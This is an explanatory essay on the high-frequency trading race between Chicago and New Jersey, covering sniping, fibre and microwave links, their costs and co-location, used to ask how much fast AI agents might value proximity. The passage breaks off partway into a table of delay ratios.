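# The high-frequency trading latency race and what it shows about the value of proximity for fast AI agents

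## How fast traders compete and what distance costs them

High-frequency trading is automated trading that places and cancels orders within fractions of a second and usually holds positions briefly. The firms that do it trade shares, futures, bonds and currencies, mostly with their own money. By 2010 they typically accounted for half or more of US share trading, according to estimates in the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

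These firms compete largely on latency, the time between an event and the arrival of a message about it or a response to it. Since about 2010 they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cables, radio towers and rented floor space to shorten it, at first by milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and later by microseconds (millionths). That spending is rare evidence of how much the owners of fast machines will pay to be near something, which makes it relevant to whether groups of fast AI systems would also crowd together.

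Between January 2005 and October 2009, the average time the New York Stock Exchange took to execute a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, according to the SEC. Over the same years, much of the trading moved from the floor in Manhattan, where people traded in person, to what Redfearn (2019), in a speech that the SEC published, called "high speed data centers in New Jersey". "Location matters once more," Haldane (2011) said in *The race to zero*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, after a period when computers seemed to have made distance irrelevant. Once machines traded in microseconds, he said, the length of the cable to the exchange decided who traded first.

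### Two messages and one stale quote

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated number of shares at a stated price or better. The exchange keeps the standing offers in a limit order book, which ranks them by price and then by time of arrival. The exchange's matching engine, the computer that receives orders and pairs buyers with sellers, works from this list. Consider an invented book for shares in a fund that tracks the US stock market:

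| Side | Price | Shares | Firm | Place in queue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.05 | 400 | C | 1 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 500 | A | 1 |
| Buy | $100.00 | 300 | A | 1 |
| Buy | $100.00 | 200 | D | 2 |

The best selling price is $100.02 and the best buying price is $100.00. The two-cent difference is the bid-ask spread, which investors pay to trade immediately. Someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents. Firm A has placed orders to buy and to sell, and hopes to earn the spread by buying from one investor and selling to another. This is called market making, and high-frequency firms do a lot of it. Firm D bids the same price as A but arrived later, so D buys only after A's order for 300 shares has been filled.

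Now suppose public news lifts the value of the fund from about $100.01 to $100.04 a share. A's offer to sell at $100.02 is now a stale quote, a standing offer whose price does not yet reflect public news. A's computer sends a cancellation. Firm B's computer has received the same news and sends an order to buy 500 shares at $100.02, with an instruction to cancel the order if it cannot trade immediately.

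If B's message reaches the exchange first, B pays $100.02 for shares worth $100.04 and gains $10 on the 500. The exchange then rejects A's cancellation as too late. If A's message arrives first, the exchange removes the offer, B's order expires and A loses nothing. The $10 depends only on which message arrives first, so a lead of a microsecond is worth as much as a lead of a second.

Traders call B's move sniping. The broader term is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information by acting before others can trade on it or withdraw their offers. Sniping differs from market makers' older worry, that they are trading with someone who knows something they don't, because B needed no private information or better estimate of the fund's value.

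Even when traders see the news at the same moment and respond with identical equipment, one of them wins the race and gets the money, because exchanges process messages about each share serially, one at a time. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) describe the process in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. A message enters a modern exchange through one of several gateways, which check and translate it. A sequencer then merges the messages from all the gateways into a single queue for each share, and the matching engine works through that queue in order. If a million messages about one share arrived at the same moment, the engine would still have to process one of them first.

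If ten equally fast machines react to the news, with nine trying to take A's offer and A's own trying to withdraw it, A succeeds about one time in ten. A has to recover its losses from its other customers. It earns about a cent a share on ordinary trades (half the spread), so one $10 loss uses up the earnings on 1,000 shares. A can instead quote a wider spread, which makes investors who take no part in the race pay some of its cost. Haldane calls the spread the market-maker's insurance premium, and sniping is one of the risks it covers.

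### Why New Jersey follows Chicago

In the best-documented races, the news traders react to is itself a price. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-mini S&P 500 is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and is worth $50 times the index. When the index is at 1,400, one contract represents $70,000 of shares spread across those companies. A trader with a view on the American economy can act on it with one order instead of about 500 orders for individual companies' shares. This is a large part of the contract's appeal, and several million contracts trade on a normal day.

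The contract trades on a matching engine in Aurora, Illinois, outside Chicago. The companies' shares trade in New Jersey, as do shares of SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the same index. Because the contract and the fund follow the same 500 companies, traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which keeps the two prices from staying apart for long. When the futures price jumps, every offer in SPY at the old price is stale until someone cancels it or takes it.

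Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how closely the New Jersey market for SPY shares follows the Chicago futures market. They identified every millisecond in which the futures price had changed since the last trade, over 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012. A typical day had about 10,000 upward moves. For each move, they counted the SPY shares that traders added to or removed from the New Jersey order book in each of the 30 milliseconds before and after.

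On an ordinary day in February 2012, in the seventh millisecond after a price rise in Chicago, traders withdrew or bought about 400 SPY shares that had been for sale near the current price and added bids for about 400 more. These figures are averages over thousands of races like the one between firm A and firm B. By one estimate, direct responses of this kind made up about 20% of all SPY trading in the period.

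A third event that moved both markets is unlikely to explain most of the correlation, because the lag between the markets changed with the speed of the links connecting them. In the earliest data, New Jersey showed no significant reaction until about seven milliseconds after Chicago, roughly the time a message took to travel between them on the cables of the day. The lag shrank by about three milliseconds as faster links opened.

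### The speed of light in air and in glass

No message can travel faster than light. *When Finance Meets Physics* (Angel, 2014) gives the conversions that traders rely on: light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, 300 metres in a microsecond and 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). These figures hold in a vacuum and very nearly in air, which microwave radio signals travel through. Glass slows light by about a third, so a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond.

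The matching engine in Aurora is 1,179 km from the Nasdaq exchange's engine in Carteret, New Jersey. A signal travels that distance one way in 3.93 milliseconds through air, at 300 km per millisecond, and in 5.9 milliseconds through glass, at 200 km per millisecond. A real cable takes longer because it bends around obstacles and passes through equipment. Laughlin and colleagues report that the fastest cable in 2010 needed about 6.65 milliseconds.

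| Path between Chicago and New Jersey | One-way | Round-trip |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through air, at the speed of light | 3.93 ms | 7.87 ms |
| Straight line through glass fibre | 5.9 ms | 11.8 ms |
| Fastest actual cable, 2010 | about 6.65 ms | about 13.3 ms |

Sending a signal through air instead of glass fibre saves two milliseconds. That is too short for a person to notice, since human reactions take hundreds of milliseconds, but it is a very large lead for a computer in a race decided by microseconds. A plausible margin between A and B is five microseconds, the time light takes to travel through one kilometre of fibre.

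Laughlin and colleagues calculate that even a beam sent straight through the Earth would beat the 3.93-millisecond limit by only about three microseconds. Yet from about the start of 2012, their data show some SPY trades that seem to respond to futures trades in Chicago sooner than light could have carried the news. They suggest that algorithms in New Jersey had begun to predict the next futures trade, or that firms had arranged beforehand to send orders to both places. Good enough prediction or advance planning can partly substitute for a faster link.

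Sources often don't specify whether a figure is one-way or round-trip. The Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, a research summary from one of the regional US central banks, says that the 2010 cable cut transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Those must be round-trip times, because the same cable takes about 6.65 milliseconds one way, or 13.3 for the round trip. Comparing the 13 milliseconds with a one-way microwave time of about 4 would make radio look three times as fast as fibre, when it is about 1.6 times as fast. Haldane's rule of thumb that every 100 miles might add a millisecond is closer to the one-way time through fibre (0.8 milliseconds) than to the round-trip time (1.6).

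Whether the one-way or round-trip time matters depends on the task. Sniping a stale quote takes one crossing, in which news leaves Aurora and an order based on it reaches the matching engine in Carteret. The trader's computer can be at either end, or anywhere on the straight line between them, without lengthening the journey. A computer beside the New Jersey engine also has an up-to-date view of the offers there and can react just as quickly to news from New Jersey. A computer that must wait for an answer before continuing is delayed by a full round trip each time it asks a question.

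### Being fast and being first

The SEC noted in 2010 that trading firms care about absolute speed and also about being faster than their competitors, "even if only by a microsecond". Absolute speed is how soon a trader acts after an event. If every firm halved its latency, all of them would gain absolute speed, but the same firms would still win the same races.

Absolute speed has a value of its own. Moallemi and Sağlam (2013), in *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading*, isolate it with a model that contains no race at all. One investor wants to sell one share within a few seconds. With no delay, the best plan is to keep an offer standing at a constant distance above the best buying price and move it whenever that price moves. With a delay of Δt between a decision and its execution, the offer is always slightly out of date, so the seller has to allow a safety margin and ask for less.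 For short delays the loss, as a fraction of what an impatient trader pays to trade immediately, is approximately

(σ√Δt / δ) × √( ln( δ² / (2πσ²Δt) ) )

where σ is the volatility of the price and δ is the bid-ask spread. The term σ√Δt is the distance that the price typically wanders during the delay. If it wanders a tenth of the spread, the formula gives a loss of about 17%. Cut the delay to a hundredth of its length and the loss falls to about 2.7%.

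Each millisecond saved is worth more than the one before, which helps to explain why even a trader without rivals might keep paying for speed. But the remaining gain shrinks toward zero as the delay does. In the race between A and B, by contrast, whoever arrives first gets the full $10, whether the lead is a millisecond or a nanosecond, so a firm that is a nanosecond behind has as much reason to spend as one that is a millisecond behind. The same is true when traders race to be first in line at a new price in the order book.

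How much of the demand for speed comes from each source is harder to say. Moallemi and Sağlam leave open whether the effects they set aside, rivalry and time priority, are larger or smaller than the one they measure. In *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues find that differences in relative latency account for large differences in trading firms' performance. They also find that firms that rise in the speed ranking after moving to a better connection at the exchange then trade more profitably. These findings suggest that rivalry matters, but they don't isolate its effect, because a firm that overtakes its competitors has usually also become faster in absolute terms.

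The division matters a good deal for AI. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed with technology, treats AI agents that search, negotiate and pay on someone's behalf as the next wave of automated market participants. Agents competing for something scarce under a first-come rule would be in much the same position as A and B. An AI collective is a group of many AI systems, often copies of one model, that work together on shared aims. It has no obvious reason to race against itself, although its members may still lose time waiting for each other's replies. Whether it would pay as much as trading firms do to be near depends on whether those firms have been paying for speed in general or for speed in a place where the first to arrive takes the prize.

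## The fibre and microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey

Between April 2010 and April 2020, the one-way time on the fastest link between the Chicago futures market and the New Jersey share markets fell from more than 7 milliseconds to just under 4. Nearly all the reduction came in the first two and a half years, and firms spent the rest of the decade competing over microseconds.

| Date | Fastest link | One-way time |
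|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Ordinary fibre routes | 7.25–7.95 ms |
| August 2010 | Purpose-built fibre on a shorter route | 6.65 ms |
| September 2012 | Best microwave network, estimated from its licences | about 4.13 ms |
| March 2014 | Best microwave service, half the advertised round trip | about 4.08 ms |
| April 2020 | Shortest microwave route, leaving out delay in its radios | 3.96 ms |
| Physical limit | Light in a straight line, depending on the New Jersey data centre | 3.92–3.96 ms |

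The rows aren't exactly comparable because the purpose-built cable's time is measured from downtown Chicago, about 60 km closer to New Jersey than Aurora is, and the 2020 figure includes only the signal's travel time.

### A straighter cable

Telecoms companies had traditionally laid long-distance fibre along railway lines, which bend. Spread Networks, a start-up from Mississippi, obtained permits to blast rock and dig a new trench along the shortest path it could find, according to WatersTechnology's trade-press report *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link*. The company also chose equipment that delayed signals as little as possible.

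The finished route was 825 miles (1,328 km) long, according to Converge Digest's *Zayo to Acquire Spread Networks*. Light in glass takes about 6.6 milliseconds to travel that far, so almost all of the 6.65-millisecond one-way delay came from the cable's length and the speed of light in glass. A Spread executive told WatersTechnology that 13 milliseconds was the fastest realistic round trip, which was about right for a cable.

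Spread's fibre link cost about $300 million, according to media reports that Laughlin and colleagues cite. It cut the one-way time by somewhere between 0.6 and 1.3 milliseconds. Some customers leased bare fibres and paid extra for the equipment to send light through them.

### Radio towers

Microwave radio is faster than the cable because air barely slows the signal, and a chain of towers can follow a straight line across lakes and hills more closely than a trench can. AT&T had already opened a 34-hop microwave relay between New York and Chicago in 1949, for telephone calls and television.

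Most microwave radios on sale in 2010 were too slow for traders, because manufacturers had designed them for reliability and capacity. Each one delayed a message by tens or even thousands of microseconds. At 100 microseconds per tower, a chain of 25 towers would add 2.5 milliseconds, enough to cancel the whole advantage over fibre. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that at least 13 manufacturers developed faster equipment for the traders within about two years. Some advertised delays below 10 microseconds.

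The builders tried to keep their networks secret and often applied for licences through companies with uninformative names. But the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the location of every licensed tower. Laughlin and colleagues used these records to reconstruct 15 complete routes that companies had licensed, or applied to license, by 1 September 2012. They traced the most direct route, filed under the name Jefferson Microwave, to McKay Brothers, which sells fast links to trading firms.

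For each route they calculated the excess latency, meaning the one-way delay beyond the time that light needs for the shortest path over the ground:

L_ex = N × L_rad + D_ex / c

N is the number of hops between towers, L_rad is the delay each radio adds, D_ex is the extra distance compared with the shortest path, and c is the speed of light. To compare the routes fairly, they assumed a delay of 10 microseconds per radio on all of them.

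| Network | Hops | Extra distance | Delay in radios | Delay from distance | Excess latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Microwave | 20 | 9 km | 200 µs | 30 µs | 230 µs |
| AB Services | 18 | 129 km | 180 µs | 430 µs | 610 µs |
| SW Networks | 77 | 150 km | 770 µs | 500 µs | 1,270 µs |

Adding the time light needs to travel the shortest path gives a one-way total of about 4.19 milliseconds for Jefferson and 5.24 milliseconds for SW Networks. (Jefferson's figure in the first table, 4.13, assumes 7 microseconds per radio.) AB Services had the fewest hops of the 15 networks but lost time on a roundabout route.

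The Earth's curvature sets a minimum number of hops. Halfway along a hop of D kilometres, the ground bulges by about D²/50 metres, so a 50 km hop has to clear 50 metres of Earth as well as any trees and buildings. With towers up to about 100 metres tall, hops over flat land can't be much longer than 70 km, and the best routes need about 20 hops.

Extra distance comes mainly from zigzags. One gentle bend that takes a 1,200 km route 70 km north or south adds only about 10 km. A planner who picks the best next tower at each step tends to zigzag, but a computer can compare whole routes. Laughlin and colleagues generated 7,700 routes over existing towers, and every one was shorter than any the companies had licensed. At that stage, poor planning added more delay to the companies' links than a lack of money did.

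Traders soon no longer needed to build their own networks. McKay Brothers began selling microwave capacity in 2012. Nasdaq and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the futures market, offered their own price data over a microwave link that took 4.25 milliseconds one way, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq OMX and CME to Trade Market Data By Microwave*. A Nasdaq executive said the aim was "to level the playing field". By April 2013, McKay Brothers advertised a round trip of 8.25 milliseconds between Aurora and Secaucus, New Jersey (McKay Brothers, 2013). Eleven months later, it had cut the round trip to 8.15 milliseconds, or about 4.08 one way (McKay Brothers, 2014).

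### Timing the links from trading data

A licence doesn't prove that a network works or that anyone trades over it. Laughlin and colleagues therefore compared the licences with their record of how markets in New Jersey responded to futures prices on 558 trading days. For each day, they added up SPY's response over the milliseconds after a price change in Chicago and found when it reached 5%, 15% and 50% of its total. The 5% point reflects the speed of the fastest firms, and the 50% point that of the market as a whole. They did this separately for changes in Nasdaq's order book and for SPY trades across all US exchanges.

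Early responses came about 1 to 1.5 milliseconds sooner from around August 2010, when Spread's cable went into service. As microwave networks started up during 2011 and 2012, the delay between the price change and the first detectable response fell from 6–7 milliseconds to 3–4. Response times dropped again in late January 2012, when the CME moved the space it rented to traders from downtown Chicago to Aurora, beside the matching engine. Until then, firms whose microwave routes began in Aurora may have had to send data downtown and back first, which added up to half a millisecond.

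The match in timing is good evidence that the links caused the change, but it doesn't show how much each network contributed. Results varied widely from day to day, and other things changed over the same period, including the firms' strategies and the load on the exchanges' computers.

The method also depends on clocks in two states agreeing to within about a millisecond. The exchanges vouch for this, and Laughlin and colleagues were able to check it because some trading firms learned the content of a Federal Reserve announcement before its embargo ended at 2 p.m. on 18 September 2013. Traders in Carteret bought $4.9 million of SPY shares 0.39 milliseconds after 2 p.m., and a large number of futures contracts traded in Aurora with a time stamp one millisecond after 2 p.m. If either clock had been off by several milliseconds, the two bursts of trading wouldn't both have been recorded so close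 to the hour.

Other markets showed a similar delay. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared trading in US government bonds in Secaucus with trading in bond futures in Aurora during October 2014. Activity in each market tended to follow activity in the other by about five milliseconds, which matches the time a microwave link needs, according to the blog.

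### What the links cost and what they could earn

In a 2013 draft of their paper, Laughlin and colleagues estimated that the faster links cost more than $500 million in total. The published version omits that total from its summary but keeps the estimates it was based on.

They assumed that each microwave hop cost $250,000 to build, the top of the normal range, because traders wanted customised equipment. The 15 networks had 554 hops between them, which makes about $139 million. For running costs they started from a consultant's rule of thumb that a tower owner charges $100 a month for each vertical foot an antenna takes up. Each hop needs two antennas, each eight feet across:

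554 hops × 2 antennas × 8 feet × $100 × 12 months = $10.6 million a year

They doubled the rent to cover power, maintenance and staff, which gives about $21 million a year, or $106 million over five years. The published figures of $10 million a year in rent and about $100 million in running costs over five years are therefore correct if the rule of thumb is, but it may be too low. *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Abdu Jyothi and colleagues, 2018), a design for a microwave network to speed up the internet, puts tower rent at $25,000 to $50,000 a year. At about one tower per hop, that would raise the trading networks' annual rent to between $14 million and $28 million.

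With Spread's $300 million, the total comes to about $545 million. The amount spent was only loosely related to the time saved. Spread's cable saved about a millisecond, while a network like Jefferson's saved another 2.5 milliseconds and cost about $5 million to build. By the same rule, SW Networks would have cost $19 million even though it was a millisecond slower than Jefferson, because every extra tower added both expense and delay.

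Laughlin and colleagues also roughly estimated the profit available in SPY alone. The smallest step in the futures price was worth $12.50 on a contract priced at about $65,000, which is equivalent to 2.5 cents on a $130 share of SPY. They attributed 20 billion of the SPY shares traded in the period, or 15% of the fund's trading, to fast responses to Chicago. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the figure at 20%.) Multiplying 20 billion shares by 2.5 cents gives $500 million.

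That is close to what the links cost, but the comparison is loose. It assumes that traders gained the full 2.5 cents on every share, with no fees and no losing trades. The profit covers 28 months in one fund, while the costs include five years of running the networks. The links also served many other trades. The calculation leaves out the latency of the links, so by this reckoning the $500 million available to whichever firms came first would have been just as large if everyone had stayed on the fibre of 2010.

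This helps to explain why firms kept building while the industry's revenue shrank. Laughlin and colleagues cite one analyst's estimate that high-frequency traders' revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012, the period when most of these links appeared. Other estimates for 2009 ran as high as $25 billion, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Companies spent similar sums on other routes. A new undersea cable between Singapore and Tokyo cost about $430 million and saved three milliseconds. Another company planned to spend about $300 million to save six milliseconds between New York and London.

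### The cable after microwave

Laughlin and colleagues estimate that, as the microwave networks opened, the one-way latency a trader needed to capture 95% of the profit in SPY fell from 8 milliseconds to 5 over the 558 days. Spread's cable was fast enough at the start of that period but too slow by the end, even though the company had cut its one-way time to 6.55 milliseconds by 2013.

In November 2017 Zayo, a large fibre company, agreed to buy Spread for $127 million, less than half the cable's reported cost. Spread had more than 60 customers, but they used less than a quarter of its 432 fibres, according to Converge Digest. Fierce Network's *Zayo gets New York-to-Chicago low-latency route with $127M Spread Networks deal* reports that the business was on course to earn $7.5 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation. At that rate it would have taken 40 years to earn back $300 million.

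Spread probably earned more in its first years. Telecom Ramblings' *Spread Networks Gets Bought Out By Zayo* (2017), a trade blog's account of the sale, says the cable drew "top dollar" from the financial world until microwave made it less attractive. The low sale price may also reflect the fall in traders' revenue, or too much fibre between the two cities. Still, the sale suggests that much of the cable's value had come from being faster than the alternatives, since it could carry prices from Chicago in under seven milliseconds in 2017, just as it could in 2010.

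### Nine networks in 2020

Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues repeated the survey of licences eight years after the first, in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (2020). They searched the FCC's records and found 57 companies with a suitable microwave licence within 10 km of the Aurora data centre. They dropped those with too few licences to reach New Jersey and reconstructed the networks of the remaining 29. On 1 April 2020, nine of these networks each ran unbroken from Aurora to a data centre in Secaucus that houses several exchanges.

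| Network | One-way time to Secaucus | Behind the leader | Towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Line Networks | 3.96171 ms | – | 25 |
| Pierce Broadband | 3.96209 ms | 0.4 µs | 29 |
| Jefferson Microwave | 3.96597 ms | 4.3 µs | 22 |
| Blueline Comm | 3.96940 ms | 7.7 µs | 29 |
| Webline Holdings | 3.97157 ms | 9.9 µs | 27 |
| AQ2AT | 4.01101 ms | 49 µs | 29 |
| Wireless Internetwork | 4.12246 ms | 161 µs | 33 |
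| GTT Americas | 4.24241 ms | 281 µs | 28 |
| SW Networks | 4.44530 ms | 484 µs | 74 |

In 2013, the best time on this route was 4.00 milliseconds. Seven years of buying, renting and building better tower sites cut that by 38 microseconds, about 1.5% of what traders gained by moving from fibre to radio. The shortest possible time is 3.955 milliseconds, so New Line could save less than 7 microseconds more, the equivalent of removing 2 km of detour.

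These times are calculated from the length of each route and leave out the delay added by the radios, so which network was fastest is uncertain. Jefferson had three fewer towers than New Line, so it was faster if each radio added more than 1.4 microseconds.

The leaders kept changing. National Tower Company acquired licences aggressively in 2013 and shortened its route over the next two years. It cancelled 71 licences in 2017 and 2018 and disappeared. Pierce Broadband completed its route only in 2020 and immediately ranked second.

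Webline Holdings survived for years with a network 10 microseconds slower than New Line's to Secaucus and 117 microseconds slower to the New York Stock Exchange's data centre in Mahwah, which suggests that the first firm to arrive did not always take everything. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suggest that Webline's customers were paying for reliability. Webline could lose any one of 85% of its links and still deliver a signal within 5% of the physical limit, against 54% for New Line. Its typical hop was shorter (36 km, against 48.5 km), and it mostly used lower radio frequencies, which rain disturbs less. A slower network that keeps working in a storm becomes the fastest one available when the others fail, so a trading firm might well subscribe to both.

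The researchers call this speculation, since the licences don't show who the customers are. It also doesn't explain the four slowest networks, which trailed by 49 to 484 microseconds and had no alternative routes that met the same standard. These may have served customers for whom four milliseconds was fast enough, or carried little trading traffic.

### Two bits per trade

Very little information travels over these links. To snipe a stale quote in New Jersey, a computer needs to know little more than whether the futures price has gone up or down. Laughlin and colleagues count two bits for each such event. With about 10,000 events in a trading day of six and a half hours, the information that moves SPY flows at roughly one bit per second, which they compare to the rate of Thomas Edison's stock ticker.

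Traders could switch to radio because their messages are short. The 15 microwave networks of 2012 could together carry about 3.4 gigabits per second, while a fibre route carries terabits, hundreds of times more. Jefferson's network carried 330 megabits per second and had a lead of about 2.5 milliseconds over Spread's cable. In that time it could send about 100 kilobytes, or some 17,000 words of plain text. A longer message would arrive sooner through the fibre, because the radio link would still be sending the end of it after the fibre had delivered it all.

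Large messages also add delay inside the network. At 100 megabits per second, a radio that stores a 64-byte packet before passing it on adds about 10 microseconds at every tower. Machines that exchange long documents or large files would gain little from a link like this.

### Responses sooner than light allows

Some trades in New Jersey came too soon after a price change in Chicago for light to have carried the news, and these trades grew more common in the months after they first appeared. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that computers were predicting the futures price. This is plausible because the Chicago order book often gives some warning of a price change. In the 10 milliseconds before a change, the balance of standing offers shifted by about 10 contracts on average. News of a shift that begins 10 milliseconds before the price change can reach New Jersey 6 milliseconds before it, so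 a computer there can trade before the price changes. Some of its predictions will be wrong, but it only has to be right often enough to cover its losses.

Orders coordinated in advance would produce the same pattern. A firm that has already decided to trade in both places can use satellite clocks to time two orders to arrive at the same moment. The 2013 Federal Reserve announcement produced this pattern on a large scale. Traders 1,200 km apart acted within about a millisecond of each other because they had the same information beforehand and were waiting for the same second. The exchange data don't identify the firms behind the orders, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the early trading came from prediction and how much from coordination.

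Both methods let distant machines coordinate without waiting for a message, but only if what they will need to do is roughly predictable. *Quantum Nonlocality under Latency Constraints* (2025) analyses the case of three servers, one at each of the main exchanges. If the servers have between about 0.2 and 4 milliseconds to act, the two in New Jersey, at Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, have time to exchange messages with each other but not with the one in Chicago. The New Jersey pair and the Chicago server then have to rely on a plan set in advance.

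Some physicists hope to improve on such plans with quantum entanglement. Measurements on a pair of entangled particles can't carry a message, but for certain tasks they let two separated machines coordinate their choices better than any plan made in advance. Zhu, Pankovich and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games*, tested the idea on historical order-book data, with two trading programs and three shares. They calculated the best result an ordinary plan could achieve and an upper limit on what entanglement could add. They found no measurable difference until they artificially strengthened the effects of trades on one another. The researchers all work for IonQ, a quantum computing company that would benefit from a positive result, which makes the negative one more convincing.

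### The route since 2020

The latest published comparison of the Chicago–New Jersey networks appears to be from April 2020. Less than 7 microseconds of travel time can still be saved on the route, though firms can also look for faster radios and shorter connections over the last metres at the exchange. Much of the visible construction has moved to longer routes, where more time can be saved. In December 2025 McKay Brothers (2025) announced a faster network between Chicago and Tokyo, with service from late January 2026. Its partner is Go West, a consortium of trading firms, so some competing firms now share the cost of a link.

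Shortwave radio can cross an ocean, unlike a microwave tower link, because the upper atmosphere reflects it back to the ground. It carries very little data, but enough for traders. Firms have used it for several years to send trading data between US and foreign exchanges under experimental licences, according to Radio World, a trade magazine. In April 2023 the Shortwave Modernization Coalition (2023), whose members include Jump Trading, Virtu, Optiver and Tower Research, asked the FCC to make such use permanent on frequencies between 2 and 25 megahertz. Amateur radio operators objected that the signals would interfere with theirs, and the US Coast Guard warned of more background noise for everyone. The traders were still pressing for an answer in early 2026, according to Amateur Radio Newsline's *Financial Traders Renew Plea for Use of HF Bands*.

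Low-orbit satellites are another possibility for ocean crossings. Bhattacherjee and colleagues expect that between Frankfurt and Washington they could be faster than the links traders were using in 2020. On a route as short as Chicago to New Jersey, the trip up to a satellite and back down takes too long for them to compete with towers.

Cables have also become faster. Light travels about 50% faster in hollow-core fibre than in ordinary fibre because it passes through gas instead of glass. Traders were among the first to use it. Lightwave's *High-frequency traders using hollow core fiber* reports that one supplier had been installing it for two years when the *Wall Street Journal* described the practice. Early versions lost too much light over long distances, so traders used it mainly between the last microwave tower and the data centre. Researchers have since reduced the losses to the level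 of ordinary fibre, according to SPIE's *Speeding light, mitigating loss*. FOA's *Hollow Core Fiber* reports that large manufacturers began adding hollow-core fibre to their product lines in 2025.

Hollow-core fibre would not make cables the fastest link between Chicago and New Jersey. STAC's *Latency study of OFS hollow-core fiber* (2021) found that a hollow-core cable saved 1.6 nanoseconds per metre compared with ordinary fibre. Over the 1,328 km of Spread's route, that would save 2.1 milliseconds and bring the one-way time down to about 4.5 milliseconds. Buried cables would still have to bend around obstacles, as Bhattacherjee and colleagues pointed out in 2018, and 4.5 milliseconds is longer than the best microwave network took in 2012.

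## Renting space beside the exchange's computers

If a trading firm uses the fastest microwave link but keeps its computer in an office 10 km from the exchange, the last stretch of fibre adds 50 microseconds. That is ten times the lead that might decide the race. Firms avoid this delay through co-location, renting space for their own servers in the data centre that houses the matching engine.

*Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026) lists where the US exchanges keep their matching engines. Borrill could not confirm the sites of two small stock exchanges, but all the others keep their engines in three places in northern New Jersey.

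| Site | Whose matching engines stand there |
|---|---|
| Mahwah, New Jersey | The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and four sister exchanges |
| Carteret, New Jersey | Nasdaq and two sister exchanges |
| Secaucus, New Jersey | The Texas Stock Exchange, IEX, MEMX and, less certainly, MIAX Pearl and four exchanges owned by Cboe |
| Aurora, Illinois | The futures exchanges of CME Group |

The New Jersey sites are between 27 and 56 km apart, so light needs 90 to 186 microseconds to go from one to another. A server in Carteret is therefore too far away to win a race in Mahwah when the news also starts there. A firm that wants to compete at all four sites has to rent space at each one.

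### What a tenant pays for

At Aurora, a firm can rent a full or half cabinet with 4.25, 8.5 or 17 kilowatts of power, according to CME Group's *Co-Location and Data Center Services*. The firm installs its own equipment, which CME Group connects to the exchange at 10 gigabits per second. CME Group also lets tenants run cables to each other, to telecoms carriers and to data suppliers. On-site technicians can repair machines at any hour. The building covers 428,000 square feet (about 40,000 square metres) and belongs to CyrusOne, a data-centre company. It holds tens of thousands of computer systems, according to *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie, 2019), a sociologist's account of the speed race.

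At Mahwah, tenants pay a monthly fee for each port, the socket that connects their equipment to the exchange's network. NYSE Texas, one of the five exchanges there, raised its port fees from 1 January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Texas Updates Port Fees* (2025). A footnote to an SEC-published fee filing indicates that the previous general increase was in 2017.

Tenants also pay to receive data from other markets. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Texas Hikes and Tweaks Fees for Data Feed Connections* (2026) lists monthly prices of $4,000 for data from 24X, a small share exchange, and $1,300 for data from the Texas Stock Exchange. PolicyRisk's summary of a June 2025 filing puts Nasdaq's feed at $3,000. The prices have little to do with distance. A feed from the Brazilian exchange costs $900, less than the one from Secaucus, 34 km away.

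A tenant that takes the feeds from Nasdaq, 24X and the Texas Stock Exchange pays $8,300 a month for the three connections, or about $100,000 a year. NYSE Texas also passes on any redistribution fees its suppliers charge. Cabinets, power and ports cost extra, and the tenant needs similar arrangements at the other sites. Even so, these connections are cheap compared with one of the better microwave networks, which cost roughly $5 million to build. In August 2025, NYSE Texas also proposed to buy hardware for tenants and manage it in the Mahwah halls, according to a notice from the SEC (2025).

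### Cables of equal length

Once every serious competitor is in the same building, the position of each cabinet could decide the race. Borrill puts the length of fibre across a co-location hall at 50 to 200 metres, which a signal covers in 0.25 to 1 microsecond. The fastest published time for trading hardware to receive a price and send an order is 13.9 nanoseconds, a benchmark record that the chip maker AMD and the trading-technology firm Exegy set in 2024. Light travels 2.8 metres through glass in that time, so a tenant whose cable was three metres shorter than a rival's could win even with a machine that took twice as long to react.

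Exchanges give every tenant the same length of cable, however close its cabinet is to the matching engine. CME Group calls its connection "equidistant". The Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE) equalises cable length across three neighbouring buildings in Secaucus, according to its *Member Readiness & Launch Guide*. Without equal cables, the cabinet nearest the engine would have the fastest connection, and an exchange would find it hard to rent the others to firms that compete over nanoseconds.

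Borrill also relays an account from John Lockwood of Algo-Logic Systems, a firm that builds trading hardware, in which the exchange timestamps each order to the nanosecond as it enters the exchange's network. Switches inside the network may deliver orders out of sequence, so the matching engine sorts them by timestamp before processing them. The race therefore ends at the edge of the network, and delays after that point don't affect who wins. Exchanges differ in this, and in the design that Aquilina and colleagues described, the race ends at the sequencer.

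Dividing the round-trip signal time by the time an agent needs for one decision gives the delay ratio. When the ratio is well below 1, decisions take much longer than messages, and distance hardly matters. When it is well above 1, most of the time goes on waiting for signals. Borrill's estimates of decision times and one-way signal times give these ratios:

| Setting | Round-trip signal time | Time for one decision | Delay ratio |
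|---|---|---|---|
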